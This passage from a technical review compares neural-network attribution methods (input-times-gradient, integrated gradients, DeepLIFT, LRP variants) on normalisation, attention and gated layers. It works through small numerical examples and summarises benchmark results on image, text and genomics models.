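During training, batch normalisation standardises each unit's pre-activation z with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. At inference it uses a stored mean μ and standard deviation σ instead, then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

γ(z − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ) z + (β − γμ/σ)

The last bracket is constant, so it acts as an additive bias. Network designers often omit a convolution's own bias because batch normalisation would cancel it, so a network whose convolutions have no biases can still have a bias in each channel. For example, with μ = 1, σ = γ = 2 and β = 0, the bias-free sum x₁ + x₂ becomes x₁ + x₂ − 1. Applying a ReLU to this gives the earlier unit on which input-times-gradient differed from the other two methods.

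Hesse and colleagues avoided the problem by using a variant of ResNet-50 without normalisation layers. Merging batch normalisation into the preceding convolution, another common step, does not help, because the merged layer has the same shift. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes merging as a remedy for LRP attributions that depend on whether the two layers are separate. Merging does not change input-times-gradient or DeepLIFT attributions, because both methods multiply by γ/σ and the convolution's weights either way.

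### Layer and RMS normalisation

RMS normalisation divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean, then divides by the standard deviation. Both compute these quantities from the current input, even at inference, and add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. If we ignore ε, doubling the input doubles the divisor and leaves the output unchanged, so both are homogeneous of degree 0, even with a learned shift after the division.

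The function x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²) is a small version of a normalisation layer. At (3, 4) the length of the vector is 5 and the output is 0.6. The derivatives are 16/125 = 0.128 for x₁ and −12/125 = −0.096 for x₂, so input-times-gradient gives (0.384, −0.384), which adds up to 0.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove the general result for layer normalisation that the attributions to the layer's inputs add up to only ε/(ε + Var) of the total attributed to its outputs, where Var is the variance of the input's entries. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, about one millionth remains. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, put the loss at 99% for these values, but it is about 99.9999%.

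For integrated gradients, the derivative at αx is 1/α times the derivative at x because the degree is 0, and the integral of 1/α grows without limit as the path starts closer to zero. The constant ε keeps the integral finite, but the attributions depend on its size. For the example at (3, 4) with a zero baseline, adding ε = 10⁻⁶ under the root gives attributions of about (3.75, −3.15), and ε = 10⁻¹² gives (6.41, −5.81). Both pairs add up to 0.6, so both are complete.

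Sampling hides the effect. With 50 equal steps and the gradient taken at the end of each, the attributions are about (1.73, −1.73). They add up to 0 because nearly all of the rise from 0 to 0.6 happens in the first thousandth of the path, before the first sample. A nonzero baseline avoids the singularity, but the attributions then explain the change from a different starting input. From (0, 4), integrated gradients gives (0.6, 0), and from (3, 0) it gives (0, −0.4), because the output at (3, 0) is 1.

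To remedy this, Ali and colleagues treat the divisor as a constant in the backward pass. The example then becomes x₁/5, with attributions (0.6, 0). These are complete, but they give x₂ no credit for its effect on the divisor. Setting x₂ to zero would raise the output from 0.6 to 1.

### Softmax attention

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's embedding. The products of one token's query with the keys give scores, the softmax turns these into weights that add up to 1, and the output for that token is the weighted average of the values. Multiplying every embedding by a number a greater than 1 multiplies the scores by a², which shifts weight towards the highest-scoring tokens, so softmax attention has no degree. Without the softmax, the output is a sum of products of a query, a key and a value, so its degree is 3 and input-times-gradient gives three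 times the attributions of integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

For a small example, fix the query and let each of two tokens be a single number that serves as both its score and its value. At (2, 1) the weights are 0.731 and 0.269, and the output is 1.731:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 1.855 | 0.072 | 1.928 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.462 | 0.269 | 1.731 |
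| Attention weights held constant | 1.462 | 0.269 | 1.731 |
| AttnLRP | 0.928 | 0.036 | 0.964 |

Input-times-gradient overshoots by 0.197, which is the variance of the two values under the attention weights. For a full attention head with centred inputs, Ali and colleagues prove that the excess depends on twice the covariance between the scores and the token vectors. The factor of two arises because the scores depend on the embeddings through both queries and keys. In the example the query is fixed, so the covariance is counted only once.

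Ali and colleagues therefore hold the attention weights constant in the backward pass, which makes the head a linear layer. The result matches integrated gradients in the table only because the same number serves as both score and value. A drawback of holding the weights constant is that the head passes no credit back through queries and keys, even to a token that determines which tokens the others attend to.

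Achtibat and colleagues argue that the softmax should not be complete in this sense. When all N scores are zero, it still outputs 1/N for each, which they compare to a "virtual bias term". Their method, AttnLRP, keeps the softmax's true gradient and splits the credit for each product of weight and value equally between the weight and the value. In the example, the resulting attributions are exactly half the size of the input-times-gradient ones, and the virtual bias accounts for the rest of the output.

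### Smooth activations and gates

Many transformers replace the ReLU with GELU or Swish, which multiply the pre-activation z by a smooth function of z that lies between 0 and 1. For Swish, this function is the sigmoid. Golden calls Swish homogeneous of order 1, which would mean that doubling z doubles the output. But Swish(1) is 0.731 and Swish(2) is 1.762, rather than 1.462. Swish is linear in z only if the sigmoid is held fixed at its current value.

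The identity rule holds the switch constant in the backward pass, which replaces the slope f′(z) with f(z)/z. This equals DeepLIFT's Rescale ratio when the reference pre-activation is zero, because GELU and Swish are both zero at zero. *AttnLRP* and *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) both use the rule.

Gated layers go further and multiply one signal by another. The SwiGLU layer in Llama 3 computes Swish(u) × v, where u and v are two weighted sums of the same input. At u = 1 and v = 2 the output is 1.46, and there are several ways to divide it:

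| Method | Gate u | Signal v | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 1.86 | 1.46 | 3.32 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.80 | 0.66 | 1.46 |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues: sigmoid fixed, gradient halved | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| Golden: Swish output fixed | 0 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

The last three rows all satisfy completeness, so it is no basis for choosing between them. Golden's choice is hard to defend as a division of credit, because setting u to zero would remove the whole output. But Golden wanted a linear map that reproduces the output, and assigning the credit to either factor achieves that.

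### Skip connections and positions

A skip connection adds a layer's input to the output of a branch. Most current language models normalise at the start of each branch, so the branch has degree 0 whatever attention or gating follows. The sum then has no degree. Take

y = x₁ + x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²)

at (3, 4), where y = 3.6. Doubling the input gives 6.6, not 7.2. The input-times-gradient attributions are (3.384, −0.384), which add up to 3, so they count the skip path in full and the normalised branch not at all.

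These models also normalise the final summed vector just before computing the scores for the next token. For any score, however large, the input-times-gradient attributions to the vector before normalisation therefore add up to almost zero. The attributions to the input embeddings need not add up to zero, or to the score.

Some transformers also add a position vector to each token's embedding. If the attribution covers only the token embeddings, this vector is constant and acts as an additive bias. *Revisiting LRP* criticises earlier LRP rules for transformers because they leave out positional encoding and so break completeness.

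### What the modified backward passes measured

The transformer rules all leave the forward pass unchanged and alter only how credit flows back:

| Work | Normalisation | Smooth activations | Attention | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | divisor constant | ordinary gradient | weights constant | no special rule |
| Achtibat and colleagues | divisor constant | f(z)/z | softmax gradient, products split equally | split equally |
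| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | divisor constant | f(z)/z | ordinary gradient | split equally |
| Golden | divisor constant | switch constant | weights constant | all credit to the linear signal |

Ali and colleagues first compared the totals of the attributions with the outputs of two trained transformers. The totals from their rules followed the outputs closely, with small gaps that the researchers attribute to biases in the linear layers. The input-times-gradient totals did not follow the outputs closely, and on a model that classified handwritten digits they were almost anticorrelated with the output.

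They then started from an empty sentence and restored its words in order of attribution, recording the probability of the correct class. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the average probability was 0.847 with input-times-gradient, 0.855 with only the attention rule, 0.907 with only the normalisation rule and 0.908 with both. Most of the gain therefore came from normalisation, which fits the near-total loss in their formula.

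Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested their rules on components inside language models. Activation patching overwrites one component's activation with its value from a different prompt and records how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates this effect with less computation. It multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, so it is input-times-gradient with the second prompt as the baseline. RelP replaces that gradient with one from the modified backward pass.

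The estimate's correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956 for the feedforward layers of GPT-2 Large, on 100 prompt pairs in which the model had to name the person receiving an object. GPT-2 has no gates and RelP has no attention rule, so the improvement came only from the rules for normalisation and GELU. But the correlation fell slightly for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, from 0.979 to 0.962, and rose only from 0.471 to 0.622 for the feedforward layers of Qwen2-7B.

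The evidence on attention is less consistent. Achtibat and colleagues removed words from Wikipedia text in order of attribution and measured how strongly the order affected the predictions of LLaMA 2-7B. AttnLRP scored 10.93, Ali and colleagues' rules 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and input-times-gradient 0.18, where higher is better. But when You and colleagues removed one word at a time from film reviews, attributions that treated attention weights as constant did better than AttnLRP. On the SST reviews, the effects on BERT, an older language model, correlated at 0.52 with the constant-weight attributions, 0.22 with AttnLRP and −0.05 with integrated gradients.

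You and colleagues also found that AttnLRP's equal split depends on the order of multiplication, as DeepLIFT's product rule does. They built two softmax-free attention networks that had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied query, key and value in a different order. The AttnLRP attributions for the two networks correlated at only 0.79, while the integrated gradients attributions matched perfectly.

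Golden instead measured whether the modified derivatives times the embeddings reproduce the model's output vector. They did for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision, while the ordinary derivatives did not. This match follows from the construction, because once the divisors, switches and attention weights are constants, every layer is linear, and without biases the contributions must add up to the output. The match confirms that the code is correct, but not that the contributions assign credit correctly. The linear map is also valid only at the input where Golden computed it, whereas in a bias-free ReLU network the ordinary derivatives give an exact linear formula that also holds for nearby inputs.

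### How software handles these layers

Ali and colleagues' rules need very little code. In PyTorch, calling detach() on a quantity makes the backward pass treat it as a constant, so a user can detach the divisors and attention weights and then run ordinary input-times-gradient. This is still current practice. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which attributes the forecasts of time-series models, computes LRP as input-times-gradient with modified rules for attention and normalisation. LXT, the library for AttnLRP, also offers a slower version that implements the propagation rules explicitly.

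DeepLIFT software needs a rule for each kind of nonlinearity. Captum replaces the gradient with the Rescale ratio at the activation layers it recognises and uses the ordinary gradient everywhere else. At the small normalisation layer above, the ordinary gradient gives (0.384, −0.384), so "DeepLIFT" on a transformer can lose credit just as input-times-gradient does. Captum also uses the ordinary gradient for any activation that the model's code calls as a plain function rather than as a layer object. Captum can report the completeness gap, which reveals many such failures.

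*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes LRP independent of layer types by applying it to the graph of elementary operations that PyTorch records to compute derivatives. This helps with unfamiliar architectures, but someone still has to choose a rule for each operation, and the tables above show how much the results depend on that choice.

Two programs that both offer "LRP for transformers" can give different numbers for the same model, because they may apply LRP's rules to different parts of it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions applied the rules only inside the attention blocks and not to the activations in the feedforward layers.

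### Two checks for any network

Anyone who can run a network can test whether integrated gradients with a zero baseline should match input-times-gradient. In both checks, F(x) is the pre-softmax score minus the score at an all-zero input, so a bias on the output alone does not cause a failure. As in Armenta's check, dropout should be off and the arithmetic in double precision. Batch normalisation should also be in inference mode.

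The first check is to compare F(ax) with aF(x) for several inputs x and several positive numbers a. If the two are equal for every x and every positive a, F is homogeneous of degree 1, and the two methods agree wherever F is differentiable. The normalisation example fails this check, since F(2x) is 0.6 and 2F(x) is 1.2. Hesse and colleagues ran a coarser version by reducing the contrast of ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of an ordinary AlexNet dropped sharply, while that of a bias-free AlexNet did not change. Constant accuracy is weaker evidence than F(ax) = aF(x), because it requires only that the same class keep the highest score.

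Second, compare the sum of the input-times-gradient attributions with F(x), which takes one backward pass. Equality is necessary for degree 1 but not sufficient, because errors can cancel. Combine the threshold unit and the saturated unit from earlier:

F = ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 1 − ReLU(1 − x₂)

At (3, 1.5) the output is 3 and input-times-gradient gives (3, 0), so the sum matches. But integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both give (2, 1), so input-times-gradient gives x₁ one unit too much and x₂ one unit too little. The first check detects this, since halving the input gives an output of 1.25 instead of 1.5. At (2, 2) the first check passes for every a even though the attributions differ, so testing several inputs is important.

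Neither check determines DeepLIFT's attributions, because both checks depend only on the function, while DeepLIFT also depends on how the network computes it. For example, the cube root of the earlier product x₁x₂x₃ has degree 1 and passes both checks, but its DeepLIFT attributions depend on the order of multiplication.

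## Measured agreement in trained networks

In ordinary image classifiers, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients differ by 79% to 98% on average. In versions trained without biases, the difference falls to about 1% or less. DeepLIFT usually scores about as well as integrated gradients on feedforward and convolutional networks, but the two differ in some networks with gates, and probably in those with attention. Most of these experiments compare how well the methods score on some test, and few compare the attributions themselves. Two methods can get the same score while giving different attributions.

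### Image classifiers trained with and without biases

Hesse and colleagues trained AlexNet, VGG16 and a ResNet-50 without normalisation layers on the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, once with biases and once without. They trained every version from scratch, so the bias-free networks could adapt to the missing constants. On the validation images they then computed input-times-gradient, Rᵢ, and integrated gradients, IGᵢ, with a zero baseline and 128 steps. Their measure of disagreement is a relative difference, averaged over all images and all input values:

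difference = average of |IGᵢ − Rᵢ| / |IGᵢ|

| Network | Difference, with biases | Difference, without biases | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Removing the biases lowers it by between 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points, less than Hesse and colleagues had expected from earlier work on biases. They suspect that the bias-free networks learn some kind of averaging within layers that serves the same purpose as the biases.

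The large differences for ordinary networks show that the two methods' values are far apart, but not that the methods pick out different parts of the picture. A map that doubled every value of integrated gradients would rank the pixels identically, yet it would score 100%, the same as a map with zero for every pixel. The measure also gives tiny attributions as much weight as large ones. A pixel with 0.003 instead of 0.001 adds a difference of 200%, while one with 9 instead of 10 adds only 10%.

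Hesse and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.2% and 0.4% to the numerical approximation of the integral. That can't be the usual error from taking too few steps, since one step is enough in a bias-free network. Sampling the gradient exactly at the baseline would cause an error, but one such sample in 128 would add about 0.8% in all three networks. Rounding seems more likely, because it can switch a ReLU whose pre-activation is very close to zero when the input shrinks, and the measure magnifies the resulting difference wherever the integrated gradient is small.

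In their contrast test, Hesse and colleagues multiplied each normalised image by a factor below 1, which moves it along the same straight line that integrated gradients follows. They also compared attribution maps for a photograph of a reflex camera at full contrast and at a factor of 0.3. For the bias-free AlexNet, both methods gave the same map at both contrasts, apart from its overall scale. For the ordinary AlexNet, the maps changed with the method and with the contrast. These results are only an illustration on a few photographs, but they match what the proof predicts.

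They also tested whether the attributions find the pixels that matter to AlexNet. The test replaces more and more of the image with a heavily blurred copy, in an order set by the attributions, and records the area under the resulting curve. Two of the four scores track the score of the correct class and two track the accuracy. For the bias-free AlexNet the results were:

| Method | Keep the most positive pixels (higher is better) | Keep the most negative pixels (lower is better) | Keep the largest attributions (higher is better) | Remove the largest attributions (lower is better) |
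|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 128 steps | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.79 | 11.68 |
| Input-times-gradient | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.83 | 11.68 |
| Derivative alone | 3.87 | 4.34 | 19.75 | 11.25 |
| Random order | 3.81 | 3.81 | 13.52 | 13.50 |

The first two rows match because the attributions match. A comparison on the ordinary AlexNet would be more interesting, because the two methods differ by 79% there, but Hesse and colleagues did not score input-times-gradient on that network. Their experiment therefore does not show how much the difference matters for finding important pixels.

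The equality saves a lot of computation. Some training procedures adjust a network's attributions while it learns, for example to make it rely on fewer inputs. On a task of predicting ten-year survival from 118 medical attributes, a sampled variant of integrated gradients needed about 32 gradient evaluations per example to match the bias-free network's performance with one. On ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues measured 1.12 seconds per training step with the sampled method and 0.0086 seconds with input-times-gradient.

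### Predicting the effect of removing several features

Ancona and colleagues compared the methods through a property they call Sensitivity-n. An attribution has this property if, for every set A of n features, the attributions in the set add up to the change in output when all n features become zero:

Σ over i in A of Rᵢ = S(x) − S(x with the features in A set to zero)

Sensitivity-n requires the attributions of any n features to sum to the change in output when those features are set to zero. When n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. When n is 1, each attribution must equal the effect of ablating that feature alone. These two requirements conflict for the saturated network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1). Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give (½, ½), which satisfies sensitivity-n for n = 2 but not for n = 1, since ablating either input alone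 changes nothing. Input-times-gradient gives (0, 0), which satisfies it only for n = 1. One list of attributions can satisfy it for every n only if the model is linear.

Real networks satisfy the property only approximately, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method comes. For a given image or text and a given n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and calculated the correlation between the sums of attributions and the changes in output. They averaged this correlation over about a thousand examples and repeated the process for n from one to about 80% of the features, which gave a curve for each method. For comparison, they included single-feature ablation, which they call Occlusion-1.

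They ran this test on four datasets:

- On MNIST, they used a network with two hidden layers of 512 units and a small convolutional network, each with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus units. Test accuracy was between 97.9% and 99.1%.
- On CIFAR-10, they used a convolutional ReLU network with 80.5% accuracy.
- On a thousand ImageNet-style photographs, they used a pre-trained Inception V3.
- On IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, they used a shallow feedforward network and an LSTM, both with 87.3% accuracy.

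DeepLIFT's curve stayed close to that of integrated gradients except on the LSTM, where DeepLIFT failed to give meaningful results. Ancona and colleagues attributed this failure to the LSTM's gates, where their version of DeepLIFT loses completeness. They did not test the 2016 product rule.

On the shallow IMDB network, all the methods gave practically the same curve, and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every n. Because the network has a single hidden layer, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients must give identical attributions for the score before any final sigmoid. Their agreement with input-times-gradient and Occlusion-1 is not guaranteed, and it suggests that the trained network was nearly linear, with each word's contribution depending little on the other words. The LSTM classified the same reviews equally well, so good accuracy is a poor guide to whether attribution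 methods will agree.

The other curves show how DeepLIFT and integrated gradients each correlate with the effects of ablation, not with each other. Ancona and colleagues nevertheless summarise these curves by saying that the two methods "have very high correlation". If, for one image and one n, both methods' sums correlate at 0.9 with the changes in output, the correlation between the two sums could be as low as 0.62. If both correlate at 0.7, the sums need not correlate with each other at all. Overlapping curves are therefore good evidence of similar attributions only where they are near 1. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods often got the sign of a feature's effect wrong, so similar curves there are much weaker evidence.

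Occlusion-1 did best for small n, as it must at n = 1, and fell behind as n grew. The reason can be seen in a sigmoid network classifying a handwritten zero, where integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle and Occlusion-1 did not. Removing pixels in Occlusion-1's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from integrated gradients did better. Removing any one pixel from the middle may have little effect, because its neighbours carry the same information, but removing many of them together has a large one.

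The MNIST results also depend on how the images are encoded. Ancona and colleagues scaled the pixels from −1 for the background to 1 for the strokes, so their zero baseline is a mid-grey image. Both background and strokes can therefore receive credit, whereas a background encoded as zero would get none.

### Handwritten digits and simulated DNA

The tests in the 2017 DeepLIFT paper measure similarity even less directly, but they show that the same two methods can score alike on one task and differently on another. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST to 99.2% accuracy. They then erased pixels to try to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For each pixel, they subtracted its attribution for the target digit from its attribution for the original digit. They erased up to 157 pixels, 20% of the image, starting with the largest difference. The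 score was the resulting shift in log-odds from the original digit towards the target.

Across a thousand images, integrated gradients did about as well as input-times-gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues took this as a sign that saturation and thresholds rarely cause problems on MNIST. That is plausible, but the test can miss differences between the two methods because it uses only the order of the pixels. The methods can also differ only on the strokes, since both give the background zero. DeepLIFT with its RevealCancel rule did best, and replacing that rule with Rescale made the results worse.

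The second test used synthetic DNA sequences of 200 letters, with up to three inserted copies of the patterns, or motifs, that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. A convolutional network learned to detect whether a sequence contained the GATA1 motif, the TAL1 motif or both. All the methods used the same baseline, the expected frequencies of the four letters. Input-times-gradient multiplied the gradient by the difference between the input and this baseline, instead of by the raw input, so a difference between baselines cannot explain the results.

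The methods gave different results here. An ideal attribution would rise steadily as a stretch of DNA matched the motif more closely. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT came near to this, but input-times-gradient jumped at a certain match strength, as it does for the threshold unit, and hardly changed beyond it. It could therefore give a weak, accidental match as much credit as a real motif.

In some sequences with both motifs, all three methods also gave TAL1 no positive credit for the answer "both present", although that answer requires TAL1. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

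### How much of the disagreement comes from baselines

Attribution methods often conflict, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that different baselines cause most of it. They first compared methods on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The methods often ranked a single defendant's features differently, but for a single feature, the attributions from most methods rose and fell together across all defendants.

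A linear model can produce this pattern. Let the output be x₁ + x₂, where x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages 2 in the data. For the input (1, 2), a zero baseline gives attributions of (1, 2), while a baseline at the averages gives (1, 0), so the feature with the larger attribution changes from x₂ to x₁. Yet the two attributions to x₂ differ by 2 for every input, so they correlate perfectly across inputs.

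Koenen and Wright then simulated data in which they knew each feature's true effect. The outcome was the sum of 12 separate effects plus noise, and the effects could be linear, bent or discontinuous. They trained ReLU networks 200 times per setting and, for each feature, correlated the attributions with the true effects over 1,000 test cases.

With linear effects, and with features scaled to an average of zero, input-times-gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were all close to the truth. With the other effects, input-times-gradient became worse and less consistent. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and integrated gradients performed similarly throughout. Both got worse with a zero baseline when zero was not a typical feature value, and using the features' averages as the baseline fixed this.

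This supports the claim about baselines, but the design favours it. When the features' effects are additive, moving the baseline shifts each feature's attribution by a constant, which doesn't change the correlation. Koenen and Wright point out that they left out interactions and correlated features. Baselines also can't explain the differences of 79% to 98% in ordinary image classifiers, since Hesse and colleagues used a zero baseline for both methods. Those differences come from ReLUs that switch between the baseline and the input, as derived earlier.

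In a last simulation, only 10 of 20 features had any effect, and the task was to identify them in each test case by the size of their attributions. When the effects were linear, the derivative alone identified them almost perfectly, although it had earlier failed to recover the size of the effects. Input-times-gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients did worse because they give an important feature a small attribution whenever its value is near the baseline.

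### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

DeepLIFT is still used in genomics, where a large recent benchmark supports the older finding that it tracks integrated gradients on feedforward networks. In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants, using data from about 300,000 UK Biobank participants. For the baseline, they set every variant to its most common form.

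They scored the methods in three ways. For recall, they planted 400 artificial variants with known effects and counted how many reached the top 1% of attributions. For precision, they added a decoy for each real variant by shuffling its values among the participants, then counted the decoys in the top 1% to estimate how many real variants had reached it by chance. For stability, they trained ten networks and measured how much each variant's attribution differed between them.

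| Method | Recall | Precision | Median variation between networks (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.4000 | 0.7678 | 0.457 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.4000 | 0.7681 | 0.456 |
| Derivative alone | 0.5850 | 0.9159 | 0.383 |

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give almost indistinguishable results here and miss the same kinds of variant. Each found 39 of the 100 planted variants with dominant effects, which need only one copy, and 1 of the 100 with recessive effects, which need two. The derivative alone found 99 of the dominant variants and 15 of the recessive ones.

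The baseline probably explains much of this. A participant with the most common form of a variant matches the baseline for that variant, so both methods give it an attribution of exactly zero. For the planted variants, this applies to roughly 64% to 90% of participants. These zeros lower the averages for rarer variants and make the two methods agree on most individual entries without testing how they handle the network. Reynolds and Pan averaged the absolute attributions over about 33,000 people before scoring them, so their results do not show how closely the methods agree for one person.

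On text, DeepLIFT has done less well. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compares attribution methods on four collections of texts, measuring how far a prediction falls without the highest-ranked words and how well it survives with only those words. DeepLIFT did worse than integrated gradients on both measures in all four collections. It was much faster, using about a tenth of the computation, but it was not a substitute for integrated gradients on these tests.

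In the most direct recent comparison, *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) applied five methods to three large DNA models: a transformer, a model built on long convolutions and a hybrid. Each was trained to predict where five proteins bind. For every test sequence, they ranked the positions by absolute attribution under each method and compared the rankings in pairs. No pair of methods had an average rank correlation above 0.373, so DeepLIFT and integrated gradients ranked the positions quite differently.

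They agreed better on the most important positions. Their top-20 lists had an average Jaccard similarity (the number of positions on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.494, the highest of any pair. Two lists of 20 with that similarity share about 13 positions, because 13 shared positions leave 27 different ones in total, and 13/27 is 0.48. Zhou and colleagues mistakenly read the figure as agreement on fewer than half of the top positions, treating it as a fraction of the 20 positions on each list. The two methods therefore find many of the same peaks and disagree mainly about the rest of the sequence.

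Despite that overlap, the methods were not interchangeable. For the protein CTCF on the hybrid model, Zhou and colleagues masked positions in order of attribution and measured the predicted probability of binding. The probability fell faster with the order from integrated gradients than with the order from DeepLIFT, whose decline was among the slowest of the five methods.

These results are compatible with the close match on the height networks, because both the networks and the measurements differ. The DNA models contain components such as attention, gates and normalisation, for which the Rescale rule has no standard treatment. Zhou and colleagues also compared individual sequences instead of averages over a population. No experiment here changes only the networks or only the measurements, so how much each contributes to the difference in agreement is unknown.

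Few researchers would notice such a disagreement. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to survey 3,575 genomics papers and found that 86% applied only one interpretability method. Even if several methods agreed, that would not be enough to show that they had found the right parts of the sequence. For two of the five proteins, SP1 and TBP, the stretches that each of the five methods ranked highest on the hybrid model almost never overlapped the known binding sites.

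## What exact agreement leaves unsettled about faithfulness

In a bias-free ReLU network with a zero baseline, input-times-gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients always give the same attributions, whether or not those attributions are faithful. Their agreement is therefore not evidence of faithfulness, because an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true. Three identical maps from such a network provide no more evidence than one of them would.

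### What agreement does support

Agreement is still a useful test of software. If the three maps differ on a network that should meet the conditions of the proof, something is wrong: the baseline may not be zero, a layer may have kept its bias, or the DeepLIFT code may not have recognised an activation. If the maps match, such errors are unlikely, but there can still be errors in shared code, because all three methods usually call the same backpropagation routine. If that routine starts from the wrong class's score, all three maps will be wrong in the same way.

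A match also suggests that the integral has converged. Comparing attributions feature by feature is a stricter check than comparing totals, because errors on different features cannot cancel. But the check needs many steps. With a zero baseline and a single step, where the gradient is taken at the input, the sum that approximates integrated gradients equals input-times-gradient in every network.

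If no proof guarantees equality, a match is evidence about the network, though a match at one input may be a coincidence. If input-times-gradient and integrated gradients match across many varied inputs, input-times-gradient is complete at all of them. By the converse of Euler's theorem, the network minus its output at zero then behaves almost like a homogeneous function of degree 1. But a homogeneous network can still combine its inputs in ways that a list of contributions does not show.

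### The smaller of two inputs

Take the bias-free network

F = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

For two positive inputs, F equals the smaller one. If x₁ is larger, both ReLUs are on and F = x₁ − (x₁ − x₂) = x₂. If x₂ is larger, the second ReLU is off and F = x₁.

At (3, 2) the output is 2. The derivative is 1 − 1 = 0 with respect to x₁ and 1 with respect to x₂, so all three methods give (0, 2), which adds up to the output. Yet F(0, 2) and F(3, 0) are both 0, so setting either input to zero reduces the output to 0. The attribution of 0 to x₁ is correct for small changes, which leave the output at 2, but wrong as a prediction of what ablating x₁ would do.

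If x₁ is the number of left gloves and x₂ is the number of right gloves, F is the number of pairs. With three left gloves and two right ones, another left glove makes no new pair, but losing all the left gloves leaves no pairs.

Shrikumar and colleagues used almost the same network in 2017 to criticise both integrated gradients and their own Rescale rule. They thought giving x₂ all the credit was misleading, because x₂ would contribute nothing if x₁ were zero. The missing credit for TAL1 in the simulated DNA task is a similar failure.

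### How RevealCancel divides the credit

DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule gives (1, 1) instead. At each nonlinearity f, it separates the weighted input changes that push the pre-activation up, with total Δ⁺, from those that push it down, with total Δ⁻. It then measures the effect of each group twice, once before adding the other group and once after, and averages the two results:

share of Δ⁺ = ½[f(z⁰ + Δ⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + Δ⁺ + Δ⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δ⁻)]

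share of Δ⁻ = ½[f(z⁰ + Δ⁻) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + Δ⁺ + Δ⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δ⁺)]

For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 2), z⁰ is 0, Δ⁺ is 3 and Δ⁻ is −2:

1. Adding Δ⁺ first raises the unit's output from 0 to 3. Adding it after Δ⁻ raises the output from 0 to 1. The average is 2.
2. Adding Δ⁻ first changes nothing, because the ReLU is already at 0. Adding it after Δ⁺ lowers the output from 3 to 1. The average is −1.
3. Dividing each share by its change gives a multiplier of 2/3 for the positive group and ½ for the negative group. Rescale would use 1 for both.
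4. The unit therefore credits 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. The other unit, ReLU(x₁), credits 3 to x₁.
5. F subtracts the second unit from the first, so x₁ gets 3 − 2 = 1 and x₂ gets 0 − (−1) = 1.

The Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff, gives the same answer. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. If x₁ comes first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ is added, so x₂ gets 2. If x₂ comes first, x₁ gets 2. Averaging these two orders gives (1, 1).

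The table compares the drops in output that each list of attributions would predict with the actual drops:

| Attributions at (3, 2) | Remove x₁ | Remove x₂ | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual drop in output | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2), the three methods | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1), RevealCancel and Shapley | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 2), ablating one input at a time | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The three lists measure different things. The first shows how the output responds to small proportional changes. Raising x₂ by 1% adds 0.02, and raising x₁ by 1% adds nothing. The second divides the output between the two inputs when there is no reason to put either one first. The third shows the effect of removing one input while keeping the other. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function at (1, 3), where integrated gradients credits only the smaller input and the Shapley value credits each with ½. They call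 the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

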